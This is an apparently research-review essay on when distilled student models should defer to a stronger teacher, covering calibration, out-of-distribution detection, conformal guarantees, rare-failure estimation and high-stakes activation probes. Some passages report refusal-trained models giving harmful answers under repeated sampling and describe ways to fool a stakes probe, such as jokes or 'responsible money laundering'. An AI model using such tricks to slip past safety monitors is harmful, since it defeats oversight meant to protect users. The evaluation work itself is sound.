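Two students distilled from one teacher probably have more in common than two commercial models, and are likely to share some of the teacher's peculiar mistakes. The most direct evidence comes from particle physics. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, distilled six teachers into five small students that pick out the sprays of particles left by top quarks. Every student improved with every teacher, but the students also closely copied their teachers, including mistakes that only their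 own teacher made. They did so even though training also used the true labels, which iterated amplification usually lacks.

Distillation doesn't pass every error from teacher to student. *ErrOPD* (2026) describes a teacher trained to put a made-up ten-character code at one position in a list, which it did in 18.5% of samples. After 42 steps of on-policy distillation, its students never produced the code in 2,400 attempts with either of two training losses. But students trained with one of the losses did learn to write something other than a real code there. The quirk was arbitrary and the training short, so a teacher's systematic misconceptions could easily spread more than this quirk did.

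The main problem for deferral is errors that every student makes and the teacher doesn't. These arise when the students all fail to learn the same thing, like the transformers that never learned the middle digits of a product. The ensemble of eight networks that badly underestimated its own error seems to have had this kind of shared failure. Mistakes copied from the teacher matter less for deferral, because handing the question back would only produce the same wrong answer.

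Students that start from different pretrained models, or learn from different samples of the teacher's answers, should share fewer such failures. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would reduce the problem somewhat but not remove it. Developers can measure how often the students still fail together by sending the teacher a random sample of the questions on which they agree. If the teacher often gives a different answer, the students' agreement isn't a safe reason to skip the teacher.

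### Compressing a committee into one student

A committee that uses far less compute than a large amplified system may still be too slow for an application that must answer in a fraction of a second. Committees can also multiply the compute used in iterated amplification, because an amplified system that sent every subquestion to three students instead of one would make three times as many calls.

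Distilling the committee into one model is the natural remedy, but ordinary distillation trains on the committee's average prediction and so loses the disagreement. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) trains the student to predict the spread of the members' predictions as well. The student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and training makes the members' actual predictions as likely as possible under it:

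$$-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log \mathrm{Dir}\big(\pi_m;\,\beta(x)\big)$$

Here π is the prediction of committee member *m*, and β(*x*) is the set of parameters the student gives for input *x*. For a yes/no question there are two parameters. If both are 50, the student predicts that all members will be near 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If both are 0.5, the average is still 50% but the standard deviation is 35 points, so the members are probably split and the system should defer. One call to the student therefore gives both an answer and an estimate of how much the committee would disagree.

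When there are hundreds or thousands of possible answers, this loss gives too much weight to how the committee's members divide tiny probabilities among the unlikely ones. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) therefore first summarises the committee's predictions as a single Dirichlet distribution, then trains the student to match it.

The compressed student can't detect an error that the whole committee shared. It also only learned to imitate the committee's disagreement, so on an input unlike those used for distillation, it might predict agreement when the real members would have split. Running the full committee on a small share of live inputs would show how often this happens.

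## Confident errors on unfamiliar inputs

A student's confidence comes from the same network as its answer, so whatever makes the answer wrong on an unfamiliar input can also make the confidence wrong. The student may then answer an input itself when it should hand it back. A learned shortcut, such as the arithmetic model's copying of an earlier number, gives a clear answer whether or not that answer is correct.

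### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved an extreme version of this. A ReLU is a unit that passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A classifier built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its raw scores are linear functions of the input. If one keeps scaling an input up, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on the scores change at constant rates, so the gap between the leading class and the rest grows without limit. For almost any starting input *x*, there is a class *k* for which

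$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_r e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1$$

where *f* is the raw score for a class and α is the scaling factor.

If there are two classes and the gap between their scores grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, the classifier's confidence is 73% at a distance of 2, 99.3% at 10 and 99.995% at 20. Recalibrating by dividing all the scores by 2 only means that confidence reaches 99.3% at a distance of 20 instead of 10. No confidence threshold can catch inputs that are far enough away either.

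The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness, or to language models, which read tokens from a fixed vocabulary. But it shows that whether a network's confidence drops on unfamiliar inputs depends on its architecture. Radial basis function networks, which score an input by its closeness to stored examples, give every class nearly equal probability far from their data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable extra class can prevent this overconfidence in ReLU networks, because far from the data that class receives the probability that would have gone to the ordinary classes.

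In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested more ordinary changes by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and snow, to photographs at five strengths each. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion increased. Recalibration on clean images kept the calibration error low only when the distortion was slight. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit. When the researchers gave classifiers of handwritten digits a dataset that contained no digits, most of the methods still produced confident answers.

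Language models have the same problem. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that question-answering models were more overconfident on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. One model's confidence detected its errors with an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar text, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. A generative model with half a billion parameters scored 0.801 on familiar text, 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets. Comparing the two only on familiar text would therefore have favored the model that was worse at detecting its errors on news and tweets.

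### A cascade on degraded images

In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann tested how altered images affect deferral. Their cascade paired a small image network, fine-tuned with Gatekeeper's loss, with a larger ResNet-18. Both were trained on clean images, and the small network deferred to the larger one whenever its confidence was below 70%. In one set of tests, the quality of each image dropped gradually over 30 frames.

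| | Clean images | Gradually degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10: accuracy** | 92.2% | 80–85% |
| **CIFAR-10: deferral rate** | 50.5% | 34–39% |
| **CIFAR-100: accuracy** | 74.4% | 51–59% |
| **CIFAR-100: deferral rate** | 78.7% | 59–62% |

As the images got worse, the cascade deferred less, when it should have deferred more, so the weaker network answered more of them. Its predictions also changed 9% to 67% less often from one frame to the next on CIFAR-10, depending on the type of degradation. Someone monitoring the system without the correct answers would have seen lower computing costs and steadier predictions, and might have thought it was improving.

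Other tests used images with a fixed amount of corruption, and random noise did the most damage. On CIFAR-10, the cascade achieved 0.69 of the possible gain over random deferral on clean images, but only 0.35 under noise. The researchers estimate that bad routing lost about 19 points of accuracy that the larger network could have recovered. The exact loss is uncertain because the figures are odd. At the mildest noise level, the small network was right 67% of the time and the large one 84%, but the cascade reached at most about 58% under noise. A cascade can do worse than both its networks only if it defers the wrong images, or if the 67% is for the small network before fine-tuning, and the researchers don't say which.

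On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, the larger network failed too. Under the heaviest noise both networks were right less than 10% of the time, so even perfect routing would have achieved little. An amplified system built from copies of the student could easily fail in the same way.

The networks here are small image models with a single fixed threshold, and the researchers didn't report how much the results vary between training runs. The numbers wouldn't carry over to a distilled language model. But the failure doesn't seem specific to images, because a confidence threshold only works if confidence falls when accuracy does.

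### Elaborate wrong answers

Jev, the commercial classifier whose confident errors other models tended to repeat, has a comparable weakness. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) had it choose the better of two answers and tested a cascade that passes doubtful pairs to GPT-6. For 500 prompts, they varied how elaborately each answer was written. The AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.870 when the better answer was more elaborate, 0.839 when the styles matched and 0.764 when the worse answer was more elaborate.

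When the styles matched, a 90% threshold was enough for the cascade to equal GPT-6's accuracy. The table shows the results on the hard pairs, where GPT-6 alone scored 90.1%. The 52% was calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Threshold | Pairs deferred | Errors among the verdicts Jev kept | Cascade's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 52% | 57 of 720 | 89.1% |
| **95%** | 62% | 31 of 569 | 89.7% |
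| **99%** | 76% | 5 of 354 | 90.1% |

The strictest threshold removed nearly all of Jev's confident errors, but GPT-6 then had to judge three-quarters of the pairs. The 90% threshold lost only one point despite Jev's 57 errors on 720 pairs, because GPT-6 would have got about 42 of the same pairs wrong.

No threshold helped on a third kind of task, where Jev had to say whether general prose contained false claims without a source to check it against. Jev was right 53.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 91% and an AUROC of 0.498. GPT-5.4 was right only 56.0% of the time, and its average confidence was even higher.

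Jev's training data are not public, so it isn't clear whether these inputs were unfamiliar or merely misleading. Either way, a deferral threshold that works on ordinary pairs lets through many more errors when the wrong answers are well written, and a developer may not notice.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

One remedy is a separate out-of-distribution detector, which sends unfamiliar inputs to the stronger system even when the student is confident. Most detectors use either the student's output probabilities or its features, the numbers its later layers compute from the input.

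Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither low confidence nor unusual features measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Low confidence shows that a model doesn't clearly favor one of the answers it has learned. Unusual features show that an input differs from the training data in ways the model learned to represent. An unfamiliar input may produce neither. The team trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as unfamiliar. Training hadn't required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two overlapped, and a standard feature-based detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

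Larger networks trained on all of ImageNet had similar trouble. With confidence thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, the detectors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The researchers also tested a language model trained to classify the sentence pairs in MultiNLI on inputs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. Detectors based on the model's uncertainty missed over 95% of the SNLI inputs and over 92% of the QNLI inputs.

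This is a slightly unfair test of deferral. SNLI uses the same task as MultiNLI, so the model may have answered many of the "missed" inputs correctly. A deferring student needs to hand over the inputs it would get wrong, and unfamiliarity only roughly predicts which those are. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *SHIFT-JEV* while building an abstention rule for small language models. They left distance from the familiar data out of their risk score because some distant inputs were easy, while some knowledge questions looked familiar but got confident wrong answers.

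Disagreement within an ensemble has a different limit, because it shrinks as the members train on more familiar data. Li, Lu and colleagues point out that it would vanish with unlimited familiar data, although unfamiliar inputs would still exist. Agreement among the members therefore doesn't prove that an input is familiar, but this isn't a reason to avoid ensembles, which did best in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

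### When detection is possible at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that, in general, no algorithm can learn to detect all kinds of unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone.

Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 10, and unfamiliar ones are spread evenly from 8 to 18. A 9 could be either. If 10% of incoming inputs are unfamiliar, the detector should let a 9 through, but if 90% are, it should flag it. The training data contain only familiar inputs, so they can't show which share is correct. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable only if

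$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

for every share α of unfamiliar inputs. Here *h* is a detector, the two terms on the right use its error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and the left side uses its overall error rate. The condition means, roughly, that one detector can do as well as possible on both kinds of input at once. In the example, a detector that never flags anything makes no errors on familiar inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on unfamiliar inputs, so the right side is zero. But with α at 10%, the best single detector still has an error rate of 2%.

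Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even if they never overlap with familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened this result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. Without further assumptions, infinitely many boundaries between the two kinds of input fit any finite set of examples.

Unfamiliar inputs can be detected in some cases where the data has structure. If they always lie more than a known distance from familiar ones, a detector can accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it flags fewer familiar ones as the examples accumulate. This separation may explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar images tend to look very different from the familiar ones. Detection is also possible when the inputs follow a sufficiently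 smooth distribution.

A detector is therefore most likely to work for a deferring student when developers can say what kind of change they expect. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

### Training on outliers

Developers can also train the student itself to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. Because the network could still be confident about images close to the noise, they also searched near each noise image for the variant that produced the highest confidence and trained on that. Confidence fell on noise and on unrelated sets of images, with little change in accuracy on the original task.

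In experiments by Li, Lu and colleagues, training with real images as the outliers improved the detection of most kinds of new object, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, of the kind a network might encounter in ordinary use. A student trained this way would have to defer inputs that it could otherwise have answered.

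Adding an "anything else" class had a similar weakness. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups.

A less invasive option is to leave the student's answers alone and train a separate calibrator to predict whether they are right. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* describes a calibrator trained on familiar questions and some from one unfamiliar dataset, which also improved abstention on other unfamiliar datasets. Finlay and colleagues instead trained models to report their confidence before and after reasoning on mathematics problems. This also lowered calibration error on science and trivia questions, though the models were still noticeably miscalibrated there.

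### Why threshold guarantees lapse

The threshold guarantees described earlier and the guarantee in *Conformal Cascade* hold only if the labelled examples and the inputs in use are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If each of two models has a 5% error allowance, the cascade is guaranteed to return a wrong answer in at most 10% of cases, but this guarantee covers only inputs like the ones used to calibrate it.

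Suppose 80% of the answers above a student's confidence threshold are to routine questions, with an error rate of 2%, and the other 20% are to unusual questions, with an error rate of 15%. The overall error rate is 4.6%, which meets a 5% target. If the proportions reverse, it rises to 12.4%, even though the student and its confidence on each question haven't changed.

When only the mix of known groups changes, the threshold can be adjusted to match. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) does this by using a classifier to estimate which group each input belongs to. The guarantee then depends on how good the classifier is, and it doesn't cover groups missing from the calibration data.

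A guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studied models that see other models' answers before giving their own. Conformal prediction was supposed to produce a set of answers containing the right one 90% of the time, but it did so only 74% of the time when the other models were unanimously wrong. In amplified systems, copies of the student often work with answers from other copies, so a threshold calibrated on a student working alone may not hold.

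Saeed and colleagues tested several adaptive rules on changes that included new subjects, new classes and reworded options. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10%, allowed a 10% chance of missing that target, and calibrated on two extra datasets as well as familiar data. A learned risk score missed the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. The highest answer probability, used with the same statistical procedure, missed it in 5 to 15, and conformal prediction sets missed it in 9 to 14. A guarantee would allow about 3 misses in 27, so the learned score came fairly close, but the researchers stress that no guarantee is possible for unseen changes.

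Their system also used a drift detector to match each input to a known situation with its own threshold, and chose a more cautious threshold when nothing matched, but this made little difference. A simpler check was more useful. It compared how often each answer appeared in a group of 50 with how often it normally appeared, and caught 95–99% of changes in the mix of classes that the other detectors missed.

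A detector that reports a change in the data may not show how serious the change is. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studied models used before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard detectors reported a change in all eight supply-chain tasks, but the strength of their signals had almost no relation to how badly the conformal prediction guarantees failed. Reliance on a single input variable was a better predictor, and the models that relied most on one variable tended to fail worst.

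Labelling some of the new inputs seems to be the most dependable way to adapt a threshold. Li, Miao and colleagues tried this in a live test on two new sets of answer pairs. With 100 labelled pairs from each, they chose the lowest threshold at which even a pessimistic estimate put the cascade within two points of GPT-6's accuracy. On the other 570 pairs, the cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly. Jev was weak on these tasks, so the cascade deferred 74% of the pairs and saved only a quarter of the cost. In simulations with about 100 labels, thresholds chosen by the pessimistic estimate lost more than two points about 5% of the time, compared with nearly half the time for thresholds chosen by the average.

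### Checks outside the student

A check that doesn't rely on the student's own confidence may still be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs if the check is a trained model. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found that probes and separate assessor models improved calibration on familiar subjects, but not consistently on programming and factual questions. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes carried over reasonably well to new datasets in the same subject, especially in mathematics, but not consistently to new subjects.

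Routers show a similar pattern. The router in *LLM Router* (2026) chooses a model using activations computed while the question is being read. It lost only 0.74 points of accuracy when it was trained on science and engineering questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences. But it lost 11.43 points when its training data excluded Humanity's Last Exam, an exceptionally hard benchmark. It still ranked models better than the alternatives did, but developers who relied on its usual accuracy would have greatly overestimated how well it would perform.

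Fixed rules avoid this problem when developers know where a student's training stopped. A student that has learned to evaluate arithmetic expressions up to a certain length could hand over every longer one, however confident it is. In the experiments by Yang, Li and colleagues, this rule would have caught the expressions on which accuracy suddenly dropped. It wouldn't catch an expression of ordinary length on which the student's learned shortcut fails. To find errors that neither the student's confidence nor a rule flags, developers need to check some confident answers at random.

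## Recognising high stakes when the student is confident

Checking confident answers at random gives every error the same weight, although some errors do far more harm than others. Converting a child's dose from milligrams to millilitres is easy arithmetic, but a mistake could kill the child. A student with a confidence threshold would do this conversion itself and hand back a harder question with little at stake, such as which of two obscure films came out first, because confidence only measures how likely an error is.

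### Weighing errors by their harm

Suppose an error on a particular input would do harm *H*. The student has probability *e*ₛ of making one and the teacher has probability *e*ₜ. Deferring costs *c*, in the same units as the harm. The expected loss is *e*ₛ*H* if the student answers and *e*ₜ*H* + *c* if it defers, so it should defer when

$$(e_s - e_t)\,H > c$$

This rule adds the harm of an error to Jitkrittum and colleagues' comparison of the two systems. Their rule, like Chow's, treats all errors as equally bad. The table applies the new rule to the two examples, with a deferral cost of 10.

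| | Dose | Film |
|---|---|---|
| **Student's chance of error** | 0.1% | 20% |
| **Teacher's chance of error** | 0.01% | 0% at best |
| **Harm of an error** | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| **Expected harm avoided by deferring** | 900 | at most 4 |
| **Decision** | defer | keep |

No confidence threshold gets both right, because the student is more confident about the dose (99.9%) than about the film (80%).

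The estimate of harm can be rough. Deferring the dose is worthwhile whenever an error would do more than about 11,000 units of harm, so an estimate 90 times too low would still lead to the right decision. Sorting inputs into a few broad classes of harm may therefore be enough.

The error probabilities have to be much more accurate. If the student estimated its chance of error at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the calculated benefit would drop from 900 to zero. Checking 1,000 of its dose conversions would barely help tell these two rates apart, because a student with the higher error rate has a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 right, and one with the lower rate has a 90% chance. Developers may not even have 1,000 checked answers to questions this serious.

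If the amplified system would make the same slip with the dose, the question should go to a person or stay unanswered.

### Errors too rare to measure

As the potential harm of an error grows, the required accuracy soon becomes impractical to check. If an error would do a billion units of harm and deferring still does 10, deferring is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of error by more than one in 100 million. To show with 90% confidence that the student's error rate is below that level, developers would need about 230 million checked answers without a mistake.

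Wu and Hilton (2024) explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* why random sampling fails here. If an event is much rarer than one in *n*, then *n* samples will almost always contain no examples of it, whether its probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Automated red teaming, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, doesn't solve this either. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that it can show how a model fails but not how often it will fail in use.

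Rare failures matter in a system with many users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that a one-in-a-million failure happens about once a day in a system that gets a million queries a day. They gave 313 harmful requests to models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, choosing the most likely token at every step. With random sampling and 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

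Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from only 500 samples. They used a form of importance sampling, altering the model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then giving each of those answers less weight to correct for the change. However, harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

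Extrapolating from less serious cases can also fail. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a method that gives each test input a risk score and uses the highest scores to forecast the worst score in deployment. On toxic prompts from real chats, the forecast was too low for all eleven language models tested.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, hopes to estimate such probabilities from a network's structure instead. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the probability of all three together by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Someone who understood the structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the results.

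The estimate in this example depends mostly on the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the real probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. Practical methods are also at an early stage. Wu and Hilton tested theirs on transformers with at most four layers, and importance sampling generally did better than extrapolating from activations. ARC's progress in 2025 was on simple networks and mathematical problems.

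In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that methods which search for triggering inputs often find none and return an estimate of zero. A student that multiplies this estimate by the potential harm to decide whether to defer would then never defer, however severe the harm. The paper suggests that a method that tends to overestimate may be preferable where missing a failure is much worse than a false alarm.

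Developers can avoid the problem by sending the most serious inputs to the stronger system, however low the student's estimated chance of error. The system then only has to recognise which inputs are serious.

### Detecting stakes from activations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes interactions. They counted an interaction as high-stakes if the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice.

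GPT-4o wrote their roughly 8,000 training examples. When they simply asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on telltale words, so they had it invent situations first and then write messages about them in different tones, lengths and languages. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could easily sort.

The best probes combine information from the whole conversation. An attention probe, for example, gives each token one score for how strongly it suggests high stakes and another for how much weight it should get, then takes the weighted average of the stakes scores. Both words in "launder money" get high stakes scores and high weights, so the probe flags the message.

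The researchers tested the probes on six datasets that differed considerably from the training data. These covered harmful requests, tool use, two kinds of medical text, mental health and attempts to provoke bad behaviour in several languages. GPT-4o supplied the labels. People agreed with those labels 86.7% of the time, and with each other 77.6% of the time.

The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or fine-tuned for the task. The probes used roughly a millionth of the computation. An attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 16 billion.

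This comparison leaves out the compute needed to run Llama-3.3-70B, because the researchers assumed it was already answering the user. With a distilled student, the probe would have to use the student's own activations, and a small student may not represent stakes as clearly. Monitors with one billion parameters did worse than the probes, which gives some reason to doubt that small models can do this well, but the researchers didn't try probes on them.

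When allowed to flag 1% of low-stakes cases by mistake, the best probe caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught about 55%. Neither would be good enough as the only safeguard. In a deferring system, however, a false alarm only causes an unnecessary call to the teacher. McKenzie and colleagues suggest a first filter could reasonably have a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, which would let it catch many more high-stakes cases.

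The harm-weighted rule also gives a low threshold. Suppose an error does 1,000,000 units of harm on a high-stakes input and 20 on any other, and deferral again lowers the chance of error from 0.1% to 0.01%, with a penalty of 10 units each time. Deferring is then worthwhile if the input has more than about a 1.1% chance of being high-stakes. A developer who deferred only when the probe's estimate of that chance was above 50% would defer far too rarely.

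Using such a low threshold requires well-calibrated probabilities, but the probes consistently underestimated stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. Labelled examples from the setting where the student will work should help recalibrate the probes, and they also make the probes better at distinguishing high-stakes inputs from low-stakes ones. McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 such examples to the training data raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any language model they had prompted.

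Hand-written tests revealed several weaknesses in the probe. It flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes could make serious requests look harmless, as could ethical language such as "responsible money laundering". A request for ways to harass people on the streets of Barcelona scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary for the city. In the training data, phrases such as "minor wound" sometimes misled the probe about dangerous situations.

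### Doubt about the stakes

McKenzie and colleagues also combined the probe with a larger language model. The probe scored every conversation, and the larger model also scored those whose probe scores were closest to the median. The system then averaged the two scores. When the larger model was a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model, sending it 40% of conversations worked as well as sending it all of them.

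This cascade hands over inputs when the probe is unsure about the stakes. A student that defers because of stakes should also hand over inputs that are clearly high-stakes. In the experiment, the larger model only judged the stakes and didn't answer the user's question.

Choosing conversations near the median worked partly because half of each test set was high-stakes. If only one in a hundred live inputs is high-stakes, the median input will usually be plainly harmless, and the second monitor would mostly review inputs that don't need a second check. The researchers advise against using this selection rule in a deployed system, where they expect a high-stakes flag to trigger further checks.

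Later researchers have built on these probes. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) continues comparing ways to combine information across tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites the work as evidence that probes can reliably detect high-stakes interactions. "Reliably" seems too strong for a probe that catches 43% of these interactions at a 1% false-alarm rate, but a probe could still be useful in a system that tolerates many false alarms.

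### Topics that always go to the teacher

A simpler approach is a fixed list of topics that the student must always hand over, such as medicines, legal deadlines and large payments. People can inspect the list, and it applies however confident the student is. It requires no estimate of the student's error rate, so it is useful where errors are too rare to measure.

Recognising when an input belongs on the list is difficult. A system that looks for particular words will defer a question about who invented aspirin but may itself answer one about giving a toddler "half of one of grandma's blue tablets". McKenzie and colleagues trained a classifier on word frequencies alone, and it did much worse than their attention probe. A trained classifier can recognise topics more flexibly than a word search, but it can also make mistakes.

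Even if the student recognised everything on the list, it would miss dangers that the list's writers failed to anticipate. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with probes, because developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor. Stakes can also depend on circumstances rather than topic. Deleting an old folder is usually harmless, but not if it holds the only copy of a company's accounts.

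A list and a probe would probably work better together than alone, with the student deferring whenever either one flags an input. The list would guarantee deferral for the known dangers it can detect, and the probe might catch some that nobody had listed.

An imperfect idea of where the dangers are can also speed up training. *Online Learning 2*, which describes an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, considers a learner choosing among several policies, at least one of which never risks a catastrophe. During training, catastrophes happen only in simulation or in front of human evaluators, so the learner can safely try bad policies before it has to choose one for real use.

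If the learner trains only on ordinary inputs, it may need a very large number of them to discover which policies are dangerous. The number depends on 1/τ, where τ is the tolerated level of risk, so a tolerance of one in a million contributes a factor of a million or more. Taylor's method trains on inputs drawn from a guess about where each policy is likely to cause a catastrophe, as well as ordinary ones. This replaces 1/τ with *a*, the largest factor by which the guess underrates any dangerous input, so training can be much faster if *a* is, for example, 100.

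A fixed list doesn't meet this condition by itself, because it gives no weight to dangers outside it. Mixing in ordinary inputs would give those dangers some weight, but the learner would hardly ever see them if they were rare. The post concedes that finding a good enough guess for every policy may be very difficult. The method also assumes that the learner knows how often different inputs will occur in use and that failures in training are harmless.

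### Asking whenever an input is unfamiliar

A student could also treat every unfamiliar input as potentially dangerous, so that it doesn't have to recognise stakes. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. At each of *T* steps, the agent's action has some chance of avoiding an irreparable error, and the product of these chances is the probability that it gets through all *T* steps safely. The goal is for the agent to do nearly as well as the mentor while asking less and less often.

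This is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues imagine a range of inputs divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. If there are many more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most of them, and the small risks add up. As *T* grows, an agent that asks at a vanishing rate can become almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though its mentor never would.

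The agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn, and if advice about one input remains reasonably safe for similar ones. The researchers call the second assumption local generalisation:

$$|\mu(x,\pi(x)) - \mu(x,\pi(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Here π gives the mentor's action, μ is the chance that an action avoids catastrophe on input *x*, and *L* limits how quickly advice becomes less safe as inputs get further apart. If *L* is 0.1 and the agent uses advice from an input 0.01 away, the risk of catastrophe on that step rises by at most 0.1 percentage points.

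The agent then works as follows:

1. It learns to predict the mentor's actions, occasionally asking at random to get more examples.
2. For each new input, it chooses an action and finds the most similar earlier input for which the mentor recommended that action.
3. If even that input is too different, it asks the mentor. Otherwise, it acts.

Learning limits how often the agent chooses the wrong action, and asking about unfamiliar inputs limits how dangerous each wrong action can be. The agent never has to estimate harm, because the guarantee covers every pattern of danger that satisfies local generalisation. But this means it also has to ask about harmless unfamiliar inputs.

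Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent's extra risk of catastrophe and its number of questions grow no faster than

$$T^{-1/(2n+1)} \quad\text{and}\quad T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$$

where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. With one dimension and a million steps, the second expression comes to 100,000 questions, or 10% of steps. With ten dimensions it comes to 72% of steps, and with a thousand, 99.7%. These aren't predictions, because the constants matter and the bounds describe the worst case. But Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 dimensions, so the theorem gives little reason to expect a language model to need few questions unless a much simpler description of its inputs will do.

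For a distilled student, this guarantee has the same limits as the one for Cohen and colleagues' imitator, because the teacher may be too complex for the assumed class and the teacher's own mistakes remain. The agent also needs a good measure of similarity. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk rose sharply above 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to treat the two spots as very different. A learned measure can easily miss a difference that matters, as the network that couldn't distinguish dogs from cats shows.

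The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards where some actions are irreversible. The agent can eventually do nearly as well as its mentor on average, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The researchers contrast this with earlier work in which the agent knows from the start exactly which actions would be catastrophic, the theoretical equivalent of a complete list.

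If the mentor can't be reached, the agent may still be able to abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that can either follow an existing policy, which could cause unlimited harm, or do nothing, which is always safe. The policy is known to work on familiar inputs, so the agent can start with these and cautiously try slightly less familiar ones. But when it abstains, it learns nothing about what the policy would have done. If every input is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely find out whether to trust the policy, so the agent has to keep abstaining even if the policy would have worked perfectly.

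## Asking for help in the middle of a task

Under all the deferral rules so far, the student either keeps a whole input or hands all of it over. But long tasks are rarely difficult throughout. A student fixing a bug might find the faulty file easily, get stuck on one design decision and then make a series of routine edits. If it hands over the whole task, the stronger system has to repeat the easy parts. Deciding at the start whether to defer also means deciding before reaching the difficult part. The student could instead ask for help with just a sub-question, a single step or even a single token.

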